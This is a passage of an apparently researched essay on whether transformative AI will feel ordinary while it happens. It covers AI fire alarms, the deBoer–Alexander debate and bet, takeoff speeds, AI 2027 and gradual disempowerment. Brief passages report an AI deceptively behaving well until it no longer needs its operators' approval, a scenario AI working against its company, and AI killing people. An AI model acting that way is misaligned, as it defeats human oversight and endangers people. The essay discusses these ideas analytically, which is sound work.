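In her view, people usually respond to danger gradually, by talking to one another. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

Grace gives examples of risks that people took seriously without any single alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and grew until the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, after which several countries restricted the chemicals responsible. Biologists' worries about splicing genes spread in a similar way in the 1970s and led to a safety conference at Asilomar, California. The bombing of Hiroshima looks more like an alarm, but she points out that Japan had not surrendered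 three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

These examples are limited because Grace was recalling cases where people did become concerned. If a group ignored a risk until it was too late, there may have been less discussion to remember. The examples show that concern can spread without a dramatic event, but not how often it spreads in time.

Grace also questions whether groups are the ones making the mistake. People may be too easily alarmed when alone, and company may calm them to a sensible level. An experiment with harmless smoke cannot easily rule this out. She also notes that many people loudly announce fears based on little evidence, especially when their own political side shares them, which would be surprising if people were generally ashamed of being afraid.

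Grace expected public concern about AI to ratchet up over time, whereas Yudkowsky expected confusion to last almost until AGI existed. He thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only when the signs were blatant, "very soon before the end". By 2025 Altman and *AI 2027* were publicly giving dates well within ten years, and many people took them seriously. If AGI is still a long way off, this counts against Yudkowsky, because such forecasts became acceptable much earlier than he predicted. If it is close, he may have been right. Nobody can yet say which is the case, as Danto would have expected.

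Grace's most practical suggestion is that people can build a fire alarm for AI. Researchers could choose a measurable threshold in advance, when proposing one would not make them look frightened, and agree on what should happen if AI crosses it. People could then act on the agreement without needing the courage to raise the alarm themselves. Getting them to honour it is difficult, because once AI crosses the threshold they may decide that it never measured the right thing, as many did with the Turing test.

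## Whether one's own time should be presumed ordinary

People who cannot be sure whether they are living through a turning point may do best to start from a general presumption about their own time. Freddie deBoer, who offered the bet on a normal American economy, thinks they should presume it is ordinary. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he made this case against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform humanity soon.

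The name comes from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that observers on Earth have no privileged place in the universe. DeBoer wants writers on AI to assume that they have no privileged place in history either. He accepts that some periods are special, but says that anyone who believes this about their own period needs extraordinary evidence. He supports this with a calculation about how short a lifetime is and a claim that people naturally overrate their own era.

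### One lifetime in 300,000 years

Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last at least 50,000 more. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important part of that history fell within a given 100-year life, which he calculates as 0.33 percent of the total. The correct figure is 0.033 percent, so his error understates his case tenfold.

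He could have done the calculation differently. A life only has to overlap with an important period, so if the period lasts 200 years, the chance is about (100 + 200) ÷ 300,000, or 0.1 percent. If history starts with farming, about 12,000 years ago, a lifetime is 0.16 percent of the total. Because all these figures are small, the argument depends less on the choice of figure than on the assumption that every century is equally likely to be the important one.

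### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was on deBoer's list of people who ignore the principle. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, he rejects the assumption about centuries.

Alexander begins by looking at known events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. That was 41 years before Alexander wrote, in a human history of 300,000 years. He says the biggest climate shock in that history is also happening now, though he concedes in a footnote that a larger one took place over several thousand years, about 130,000 years ago. Nobody should be surprised that nuclear weapons appeared in the twentieth century rather than the Stone Age.

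Alexander then argues, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, that the right calculation depends on the kind of event. An asteroid strike is equally likely in any year, so deBoer's method works for it. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so the chance that he or she is alive at a given time depends on how many people are alive then. About 7 percent of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, a figure deBoer himself cites as evidence that the present is less crowded than people think.

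Inventions depend on earlier inventions and on the wealth to develop them, so Alexander assumes they are spread evenly over technological and economic progress. He measures progress by world output, which he says rose from about $40 trillion a year at deBoer's birth to about $120 trillion. By that measure, two-thirds of all progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

But absolute amounts exaggerate recent gains. In Alexander's example, a new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than early farming did if it raised one from 10 to 100. He therefore prefers logarithms, which count every doubling equally:

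share of progress in one lifetime = ln(output now ÷ output at birth) ÷ ln(output now ÷ output at the start)

This gives him about 20 percent. He also tries total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital that went into it. Reading roughly from a chart, he estimates that 15 percent of its growth, on a logarithmic scale, happened during deBoer's lifetime. He settles on 15 percent as the chance that the greatest technological advance so far falls within deBoer's life.

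To extend this to the future, Alexander uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of farming or industry. Such a change has happened twice, so he doubles 15 percent to get about 30 percent. As a check, he notes that the last one was only three or four lifetimes ago.

| What the events are spread evenly over | Example | Chance in one lifetime |
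|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | About 7% |
| Technological progress | The greatest advance so far | About 15% |
| Technological progress, with two past cases | A change like farming or industry | About 30% |

### How firm the last two figures are

Alexander is right that inventions are not spread evenly across the years, and this is enough to refute the 0.033 percent figure. His own figures are much rougher than the table makes them look, as he partly admits.

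These percentages depend on when progress starts. Output gives 20 percent only if the count starts at about half a trillion dollars a year, very roughly the size of the world economy in the late Middle Ages. But one of Alexander's two past cases is the invention of farming, which came thousands of years earlier. If the count starts just before farming, with four million people each living on the equivalent of $1,000 a year, DeBoer's lifetime contains about 11 percent of all progress, and doubling that gives 21 percent instead of 30. The productivity figures have the same problem, because no productivity series goes back anywhere near the beginnings of farming.

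Two past cases are also too few to estimate precisely how often great changes happen. If such changes arrive at random as progress accumulates, then with Alexander's 15 percent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate puts the chance of one in a single lifetime between about 4 and 66 percent.

Growth is also probably not a good guide to when a revolution begins, because most of the growth comes afterwards. In Britain, output per head rose by only about a quarter between 1760 and 1831. Someone using Alexander's method at the time would have seen little progress in their lifetime and thought a revolution unlikely when one had already started.

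The two men were also answering slightly different questions. DeBoer asked about the most important period in all of human history, including the future. Alexander's 15 percent concerns the greatest advance so far, which a later one could surpass. He has the same difficulty with human extinction. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all people would have been alive to see it, which is about the chance of being born in North America. But if humanity lasts for millions of years, trillions of people will live without seeing its end. Alexander says he doesn't know how to turn this into a probability.

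He doesn't want anyone to rely on these starting figures for long. A baby has a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, he writes, but one who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should forget that number at once. How much the starting figure matters depends on how strong the evidence is. If someone sees evidence that is a hundred times likelier if a great change is coming than if it isn't, they should move from 0.033 percent to about 3 percent, or from 30 percent to about 98 percent. So when the evidence is moderately strong, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the starting figure is based on years or on progress. Seeing the Hollywood sign is strong enough evidence to outweigh either starting figure, and people disagree about whether anything AI has done so far is nearly as strong.

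### DeBoer's rejoinder

DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. This is true if extraordinary times are rare, but it doesn't conflict with Alexander's estimate of a 30 percent chance of a new industrial revolution, which leaves a 70 percent chance that none comes.

He also objected that Alexander's method would have given someone living in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s as much reason to think their own time was extraordinary. This objection seems weaker than he intended, because many of those people would have been right.

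DeBoer's main argument is that progress has slowed. He relies on the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which finds that American life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. DeBoer imagines one American who jumps from 1910 to 1960 and another who jumps from 1960 to 2010. The first would find running water, electric light and refrigerators in nearly every home, and a car outside most of them. By deBoer's figures, infant mortality would have dropped from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. The second would find better versions of the same things, and infant mortality down to 0.6 percent. He makes the same point by comparing the fifteen years between the first iPhone and the iPhone 14 with the fifteen between Sputnik, the first satellite, and the last moon landing.

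This is a good reason to distrust charts in which progress curves smoothly upwards for ever. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's 15 percent, because he took that figure from productivity data that already include the slowdown. It matters more for the years ahead, because if progress is slowing, the rest of a person's life will contain a smaller share of it than the past did.

The slowdown also creates a problem for deBoer's own principle. If no other century changed daily life as much as 1870–1970 did, then people alive in 1900 were living in a special period, but the principle would have led them to dismiss that idea as vanity.

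Much of the rejoinder is about feelings. DeBoer thinks people drift back towards a personal level of happiness whatever happens, and that remarkable devices come to seem boring "at a relentless pace". The Nintendo 64 felt revolutionary to him in a way that the far more powerful PlayStation 5 Pro did not. Altman also says that wonders become routine. But deBoer expects human gene editing to transform many parts of life within a century. So his "mundane universe" allows for very large changes, as long as people still have everyday chores such as laundry.

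### Chronocentrism

DeBoer's claim that people overrate their own era doesn't depend on this arithmetic. He calls the tendency nearly universal but offers no evidence for it. The American futures researcher Jib Fowles had already named it chronocentrism in a 1974 article in the journal *Futures*, defining it as the belief that one's own times are paramount and that other periods pale beside them. Tom Standage used a similar word in *The Victorian Internet* (1998), a history of the telegraph, to warn that people in the 1990s were making claims for the internet that their great-great-grandparents had made for the cable.

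Examples of people who thought their own time extraordinary are easy to find. The organisers in Burlington in 1858 thought the Atlantic cable was the greatest event of an astonishing age. In 1831 the young John Stuart Mill wrote that almost everyone was convinced "the times are pregnant with change". He thought posterity would remember the nineteenth century for one of the greatest revolutions in history.

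Mill's essay gives some reason to doubt that vanity alone makes people think their own age is special. He was right that his century would bring great change, although he was thinking mainly of opinions and institutions, and he later expected economic growth to end. He also believed that the habit of comparing one's own age with others had only recently become widespread. If so, chronocentrism may be more a response to living in a society that changes visibly within a lifetime than a fixed part of human nature.

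Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people see their own time as exceptional. In 1985 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked about 1,400 Americans to name the most important national or world events of the past fifty years. People tended to choose events from their own teens and twenties, which suggests they gave extra weight to their own lives, but more to their youth than to the present. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether humanity was living in the end times, and 39 percent said yes while 58 percent said no.

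Other research suggests that people may underrate the changes ahead. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported that their personalities, values and tastes had changed a good deal in the past ten years, but expected them to change much less in the next ten. The study concerned people's own lives, so it is only suggestive about history. But people who think change has mostly finished, as these participants did, are unlikely to expect a revolution.

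Strong evidence of chronocentrism would show that the feeling of living in special times is weak evidence that the times are special, because people would have that feeling either way. Even so, it would not show that the present is ordinary. The probability that the present is special would return to what it was before the feeling was counted as evidence.

### Someone aged 50 in 1945

People today may also be too slow to believe that the world could change radically. By the end of 1945, a 50-year-old had seen the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapse, two world wars, the rise of communism, and the invention of the atomic bomb. Cars, radio and aeroplanes had gone from curiosities to common technologies. An American who is 50 in 2026 has seen the Soviet Union fall, the attacks of September 2001, a financial crisis, a pandemic, and the arrival of the internet and the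 smartphone. These are large changes too, but the earlier period was more violent.

A person with the first set of memories might well have found forecasts of transformative AI easier to accept. Serious people in that period thought very large changes were possible. In 1928 governments signed a treaty renouncing war. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill made pressing the British navy to switch from coal to oil a large part of his work as a minister. Few leading politicians since have given so much attention to where a technology was heading.

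DeBoer treats fifty years of slower change as evidence that the future will be quiet. On this argument, those years may instead have given people a misleading baseline for how much the world can change, like a young fisher's baseline for how many fish the sea can hold.

Part of the difference may come from the type of progress. A first car or washing machine changes a family's weekly routine, but when a vaccine or new drug makes a disease rare, most families live as they did before, and nobody can tell who would have died without it. Scientists have learned to read and edit DNA within the lifetime of someone who is now 50, and most people have had no reason to notice.

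The comparison rests on impressions, though. We remember Keynes's forecast because Keynes was famous, and some eminent scientists now make equally dramatic forecasts about AI. Macaulay expected his readers of 1830 to think him insane, so people in an age of upheaval were not always easy to convince. The median age of Americans has also risen, from about 30 in 1945 to about 39 now, and older people may be harder to excite about the future in any decade. Later generations also had some reason to become warier, because the treaty of 1928 did not prevent war and the fifteen-hour week did not arrive. DeBoer gives a small example in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), where he recalls that a distinguished geneticist told his school class in 1998 that the human genome project would do away with doctors within ten years.

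### The wager

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the economy would be normal on 14 February 2029. He chose economic measures because they are fairly objective. In a passage that Kling quotes, he wrote that terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". He listed 17 conditions and would lose if any of them failed.

Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site where people mostly bet with play money, gave each condition its own probability. The table shows six of the conditions and their odds in April 2026, taken from the question *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

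| Condition | Traders' estimate that it will hold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment no higher than 18% | 89% | Nearly 15% in April 2020, about 25% in 1933 |
| Output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% | Fell by about 26% from 1929 to 1933 |
| Productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three | 78% | 2.7% in 2025 |
| Share prices (the S&P 500 index) between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% | Fell by about 57% from 2007 to 2009 |
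| Inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year | 89% | 8% in 2022 |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% | Depends on how narrow the category is |

The other conditions cover areas such as employment in professional services, the pay of computing staff and the share of wealth held by the richest. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61 percent in late February. Multiplying the separate probabilities, as if the conditions were independent, gives only about 8 percent, so traders evidently expected them to hold or fail together. The chance that all 17 hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition, which was 71 percent, so 61 is close to the maximum.

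The weakest condition is a poor test of AI's effect on society. If "category" includes small occupations such as interpreters and translators, one of them could lose half its jobs without most people noticing. In *zeshen's Shortform*, the LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except that one.

In an interview reported by TBPN, deBoer said Alexander declined the three-year bet and proposed ten years instead, which deBoer called a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. This is only deBoer's account, and the counteroffer isn't clearly a retreat. Someone who put the chance of an economic upheaval by early 2029 at 30 percent would be foolish to bet on it at even stakes, but could still think it much more likely than deBoer does. The two had not agreed on terms when the interview appeared.

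Alexander had asked traders a related question, whether by 2028 there would be a visible break in the trend of American output, unemployment or productivity that most economists blamed directly on AI. *Markets by Scott Alexander* showed a 42 percent chance in June 2026. A visible break is a much lower bar than 18 percent unemployment, yet traders gave it about the same chance as deBoer losing his bet. This is partly because deBoer could lose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a crash or another pandemic. A commenter on Kling's page, evidently deBoer, says he found it hard to set thresholds that such disasters would not cross.

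### Whether a normal economy would mean a normal life

DeBoer could win the bet even if life in the country felt far from normal. He could win with unemployment at 17 percent, which would be the worst since the 1930s. He could also win if output and productivity both grew by 6 percent a year for three years. If growth had previously been 2 percent, people who judge what is normal by the average of the previous five years would find the economy about 16 percent above normal by the third year, instead of the usual 6.

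The thresholds would also have missed most of the Industrial Revolution. Someone in Britain could have offered the same bet every three years from 1760 to 1830, and output and productivity would never have grown fast enough to cross the upper limits. Even the number of handloom weavers, which fell by four-fifths between 1820 and 1850, declined by an average of only about 16 percent every three years. The person offering the bet would have been most likely to lose around 1800, when bad harvests, rather than machines, pushed average inflation to roughly 20 percent a year.

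The atomic bomb would not have affected the result either. It shook people all over the world within a day, while the bet would have depended on how smoothly soldiers found civilian work. DeBoer designed the wager to test whether AI wrecks or supercharges the American economy by 2029, and it is a reasonable test of that. Finding out whether those years felt ordinary would require asking people repeatedly as they lived through them.

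## Forecasts that AI will change society faster than people can adjust

People who expect AI to feel like a break in history mostly rely on the argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI improves itself faster and faster, people will have less and less time to get used to each advance.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

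In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected some warning, as machines took over more skilled work. But he thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, and that all the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

### What people would notice in *AI 2027*

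*AI 2027* presents this argument as a story told almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to do more and more of its research. The forecasters express the resulting speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would have in ten weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Research multiplier | What the public notices |
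|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | About 2 | Junior programmers struggle to find work, share prices are up 30 percent on the year, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January to June 2027 | 3, rising to 10 | Little, because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself |
| July 2027 | Between 10 and 25 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheap version, and firms almost stop hiring programmers |
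| September 2027 | 50 | Nothing of OpenBrain's newest system |
| October 2027 | At least 50 | A leaked memo warns that the newest system may be working against the company, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem |

For most of 2027, few people can see the fastest changes. OpenBrain's researchers wake up each day to another week's worth of progress, while the public is still arguing about products. In July, "everyone knows something big is happening but no one agrees on what it is." The public reacts strongly, with 60 percent of Americans disapproving of OpenBrain and only 25 percent approving, but they are reacting to job losses and to a product weaker than the system OpenBrain has had since March.

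AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the fictional AI company OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and most people enjoy a short period of growing wealth before AI kills them in 2030. So even the best-known forecast of change too fast for people to adjust to includes a period that many people would find pleasant.

The forecasters never treated these dates as firm. When the scenario came out, one of them, Eli Lifland, already had a median date of 2030 for AI that could outdo the best programmers. The forecasters also thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than in the scenario. In July 2025 they moved their model's median a year and a half later.

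In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace from April 2025 onwards, the events it predicted for December 2027 would happen in about May 2029. Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for fully automated coding earlier again, to roughly 2028 and 2030. A delay of a year or two matters a lot to a government that has to prepare, but it would do little to make the change feel gentler once it began.

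### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The same goes for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in n years, its yearly growth is

growth = 2^(1/n) − 1

| Time to double | Growth per year | Size after ten years |
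|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | 1.2 times |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | About 1,000 times |

Rich countries' economies usually grow by about 2 percent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades, and grew by about 5 percent a year during the boom of the 1960s. In Christiano's slow takeoff, which is slow only compared with the alternative, growth would reach 19 percent a year, and a family whose income kept pace would go from $60,000 to $120,000 in four years. Someone who judges what is normal by the past five years would find the economy 63 percent bigger than normal, compared with 6 percent when growth is 2 percent.

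AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for cases in which the economy doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution was not among them. Estimates for such early dates are very rough, but on this evidence a fast takeoff of this kind would be the first in about 5,000 years.

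In a September 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano both came close to saying that people would feel a slow takeoff more than a fast one. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built AGI, because a worse version of an invention is easier to build and usually has much of the same effect. People would therefore live through years of upheaval before AGI arrived.

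Yudkowsky expected much less change until the end, writing that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In his view, regulators and slow organisations keep economic growth near its usual rate. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approving and distributing the vaccine takes most of the time. Growth would depart from that rate only when an AI could get around such obstacles entirely. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth going from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that this misread his view, because he didn't expect anyone to live through 3,000 percent growth.

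Whether AI changes society faster than people can adjust depends largely on whether a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but have not made even a tenth of the progress humans made toward reaching the moon. Christiano thought this analogy was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for technological ability, while companies deliberately try to make each AI model useful. Since 2021, companies have sold many useful AI systems well before AGI, which fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. These products have not brought the economy close to doubling in four years, however.

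Even steady progress in AI could look abrupt in the economic figures. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent. The whole economy grows by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the third, which a government might attribute to good policy. In the seventh year it grows by 38 percent. If the AI part quadrupled every year instead, the economy would double within one year before completing any four-year doubling, even though the AI part had grown at a constant rate.

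Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He writes that every point on Mount Everest is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He is discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

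### Altman and Karpathy on why it might feel ordinary

Altman, who thinks transformative change can feel ordinary to the people living through it, imagines that AI could do a decade's research in a year or even a month, and that robots might one day run the whole supply chain for building more robots. He gives several reasons why people could cope with this.

He thinks much of life would carry on, and that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. People's expectations would rise along with what AI could do, so they would always be looking ahead to the next improvement. He also thinks people would keep finding work to do for one another, because they care about other people and don't care much about machines. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would be getting richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never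 afford before. They would adopt these policies gradually, and people would see how much had changed only after a few decades.

As his best evidence, he says that in 2020 a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, yet the next five years felt fairly normal. He concludes that progress always "looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

This is close to Kevin Kelly's argument about exponential charts, which fails if growth keeps speeding up. Altman says progress will keep accelerating, so each period should feel more dramatic than the last. Five years of manageable change are limited evidence about how people would handle five years of change ten times as fast. He also makes his forecast conditional on companies first solving the problem of making AI act as people want.

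Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and could not find them. The first iPhone had no app store, and phones changed daily life over so many years that growth looked the same as before. He expects AI's effects to be just as gradual, with growth staying at about 2 percent.

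He gave call centres as an example. A company might let AI handle 80 percent of the calls and have each remaining worker supervise five AI systems, rather than replace everyone at once. He would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because the company might find it had gone too far and hire people back.

Patel objected that growth has changed speed before. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised it from about 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent without any single decisive invention. He thinks AGI could speed it up again because it would be labour itself rather than a tool for workers. Billions of capable new minds could start companies and find their own place in the economy, much as a skilled immigrant does. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen as places that grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades. But those cities could copy technology that already existed elsewhere,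 which the world as a whole cannot do.

Karpathy said he was suspicious of the growth figures from before the Industrial Revolution, but the British evidence mostly supports Patel on this point. Growth rose permanently, but too gradually for most people to notice, which supports Karpathy's belief that nobody should expect a sudden jump.

The two men may also disagree because they differ on how much work AI could do. Karpathy guessed that work that can be done entirely from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put knowledge work at about 75 percent of economic value in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025). His figure is a rough estimate based on an AI model's answer, and it includes the mental part of partly physical jobs. But if it is even roughly right, 2 percent growth is hard to reconcile with AI that can do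 all knowledge work.

Karpathy's prediction of ordinary growth figures does not imply that life will feel ordinary. He told Patel that a world full of these systems would be "extremely foreign", and that people would probably lose understanding and control of it bit by bit.

### Getting used to AI or ignoring it

Altman writes that most people are already "pretty used to" AI. Mowshowitz disputes this in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). He thinks people have got used to AI only by finding ways to ignore most of it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses and never find out what else it can do. He said even he had not had time to work out everything the best models of the day could do for him.

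He supports this by listing things that were still surprisingly rare in 2025 even though AI already made them possible, such as convincing scams, floods of fake accounts and very large productivity gains. The tiny share of ChatGPT users who chose its "thinking" models also fits his argument.

Mowshowitz calls the present the "calm before the storm". The calm of recent years suggests people could adjust to more if they have already adjusted to what AI can do. But if they have mostly ignored it, a lot of change is already possible and has not happened yet. It could happen quickly once a company builds a product that needs no effort from its users, or once criminals learn what the tools can do.

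He is probably right that many people have not adjusted, but the storm he predicts doesn't follow from that. People have left plenty of useful inventions largely unused for decades, and someone who can ignore a technology for years is experiencing it as ordinary.

Mowshowitz also doubts Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that people can't adapt to being killed, and that a worker can't adapt to a competitor who is better at everything. After computers overtook people at chess, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the person stopped adding anything. More people than ever play chess for pleasure, but nobody hires a grandmaster to find the best move. Mowshowitz also complains that Altman sets a very low bar for continuity, since people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC.

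### Whether people could still absorb change at these speeds

Earlier technologies came to seem ordinary partly because they spread slowly. At the speeds in these forecasts, slow adoption would still protect some people for a while. Even in *AI 2027*, the Defense Department adopts AI slowly because of its procurement rules. But in Davidson's model, the share of work that AI can do rises by about 27 percentage points a year, so a hospital that took ten years to adopt a new system would still be installing AI from before the takeoff long after the takeoff had ended.

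Slow adoption can also hide a change from the people it will affect. Patel suggested that as AI takes over more of a job, the worker who does the last 1 percent might become very valuable, because everything else depends on her. Her pay could rise until AI could do that part too, and then collapse. Mowshowitz doubts that pay would rise in most jobs, because many displaced workers could do the last 1 percent. He expects a rise only where qualified people are scarce, as in radiology. Where Patel is right, though, workers would earn the most just before their careers ended.

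People would keep adjusting their sense of what is normal, but perhaps not fast enough. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the first AI that outdoes the best programmers and superintelligence, or nearly four years if progress is five times slower. Even at the faster pace, people might well stop marvelling at each new model, since they may get used to a new chatbot within weeks. Changing a job, a savings plan or a choice of degree takes longer. A student who started a four-year course at the beginning of Davidson's three-year period would graduate after AI had learned to do every job she was training for.

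Faster change would make it harder to recognise a turning point as it happens. If people need a year to realise that something important has happened, the delay hardly matters for a technology that spreads over fifty years, but a nine-month takeoff would be over before they realised. Secrecy would add to the delay. In *AI 2027*, for example, the public learns about the most important system from a leak. But a change recognised late doesn't feel ordinary for long, and people may then feel several years of change in a few weeks.

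### What happened in early 2020

Something like this happened in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. China sealed off the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, yet American share prices reached a record high on 19 February. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior US health official, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, but most Americans carried on as before.

On 1 March 2020 the United States had fewer than a hundred confirmed cases of Covid-19 in a population of 330 million. Confirmed cases then doubled about every three days, a rate that turns a hundred cases into about 100,000 in thirty days. On 11 March the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, the National Basketball Association suspended its season, and the actor Tom Hanks said he had the virus. By the end of the month there were about 190,000 confirmed cases, and most states had told people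 to stay at home. Wider testing explained part of the increase, but hospitals in New York were also filling up.

Mowshowitz compares self-driving cars to Covid-19 in January 2020, though he welcomes the cars. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, went from 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and forecasters expected about 500,000 by the end of that year. That would be only about 0.5 percent of American taxi and ride-hailing trips, too few for most people to notice. If the number kept doubling every eight months, robotaxis would provide half of all such trips in about four and a half years, with most of the increase in the last year and a half.

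The comparison with the pandemic fails in several ways. A virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it, but a firm has to choose to buy an AI system, and regulators can keep robotaxis out of a city. People also have far more time to react when doublings take months instead of days. Epidemiologists could roughly predict how many infections would follow from a hundred cases, because each infected person passed the virus to two or three others. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting from an AI model's test scores what will happen to accountants.

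Much of the suddenness of the COVID-19 pandemic also came from governments closing schools and businesses on particular dates. AI may never cause a single day of abrupt change like 11 March 2020. People remember early 2020 because the outbreak became a pandemic. In 2003, people outside the few places that SARS reached could have ignored the early reports of it without much harm.

Yudkowsky also cited the pandemic as a reason to doubt that people would respond as AI safety researchers hoped once AI became impossible to ignore. The world had clearly reacted to Covid-19, he wrote, but regulators kept their usual pace and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. People also got used to the danger. In 2022, when most of the country had gone back to normal life, the virus killed more than 180,000 Americans.

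### Whether calm is a sign of safety

If people can ignore a danger while it grows, a quiet year may not mean they are safe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any dramatic event.

They argue that large institutions serve people's interests even moderately well because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some power, because they can strike, shop elsewhere or refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do the work, fight the wars and generate the tax revenue, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. This already happens in a mild form in states that live on oil money, where rulers depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less.

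Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company replaces a team with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each decision looks sensible and may make life more pleasant. People who lose influence over the economy also lose some of their ability to change the law, which makes the economic change harder to reverse. Karpathy similarly forecasts many competing AI systems, each working for somebody at first, whose combined effects nobody controls.

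Calm could also be deceptive. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understood its situation well enough might avoid doing anything its operators disliked until it no longer needed their approval. Until then, the operators would credit themselves for its good behaviour.

The best reply to Kulveit and his colleagues is that if each person had a capable AI adviser that acted in her interest, it could warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others while they still had votes and property. Earlier generations had nothing like this when factories or railways changed the balance of power. This would require companies to know how to build trustworthy advisers and to want to sell them. Even then, people who understand a problem may fail to act together, as they often have on climate change. Still, if individual AI systems can be trusted, gradual disempowerment is far from inevitable.

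The argument is more sensible if it treats calm as much stronger evidence against some dangers than others. If both trouble and calm were signs of danger, no observation would seem to count against it, and it would not be useful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that people are slowly losing control. She expects five calm years with a probability of 90 percent if they are and 95 percent if they aren't. After five calm years, she should lower her estimate only to 29 percent. If her 30 percent had instead been for a sudden, visible catastrophe that left only a 20 percent chance of five calm years, she should lower it to about 8 percent. She could learn more about gradual disempowerment by checking whether wages still make up most of people's income, and whether governments can still reverse a decision to rely on AI.

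### What forecasting panels expect

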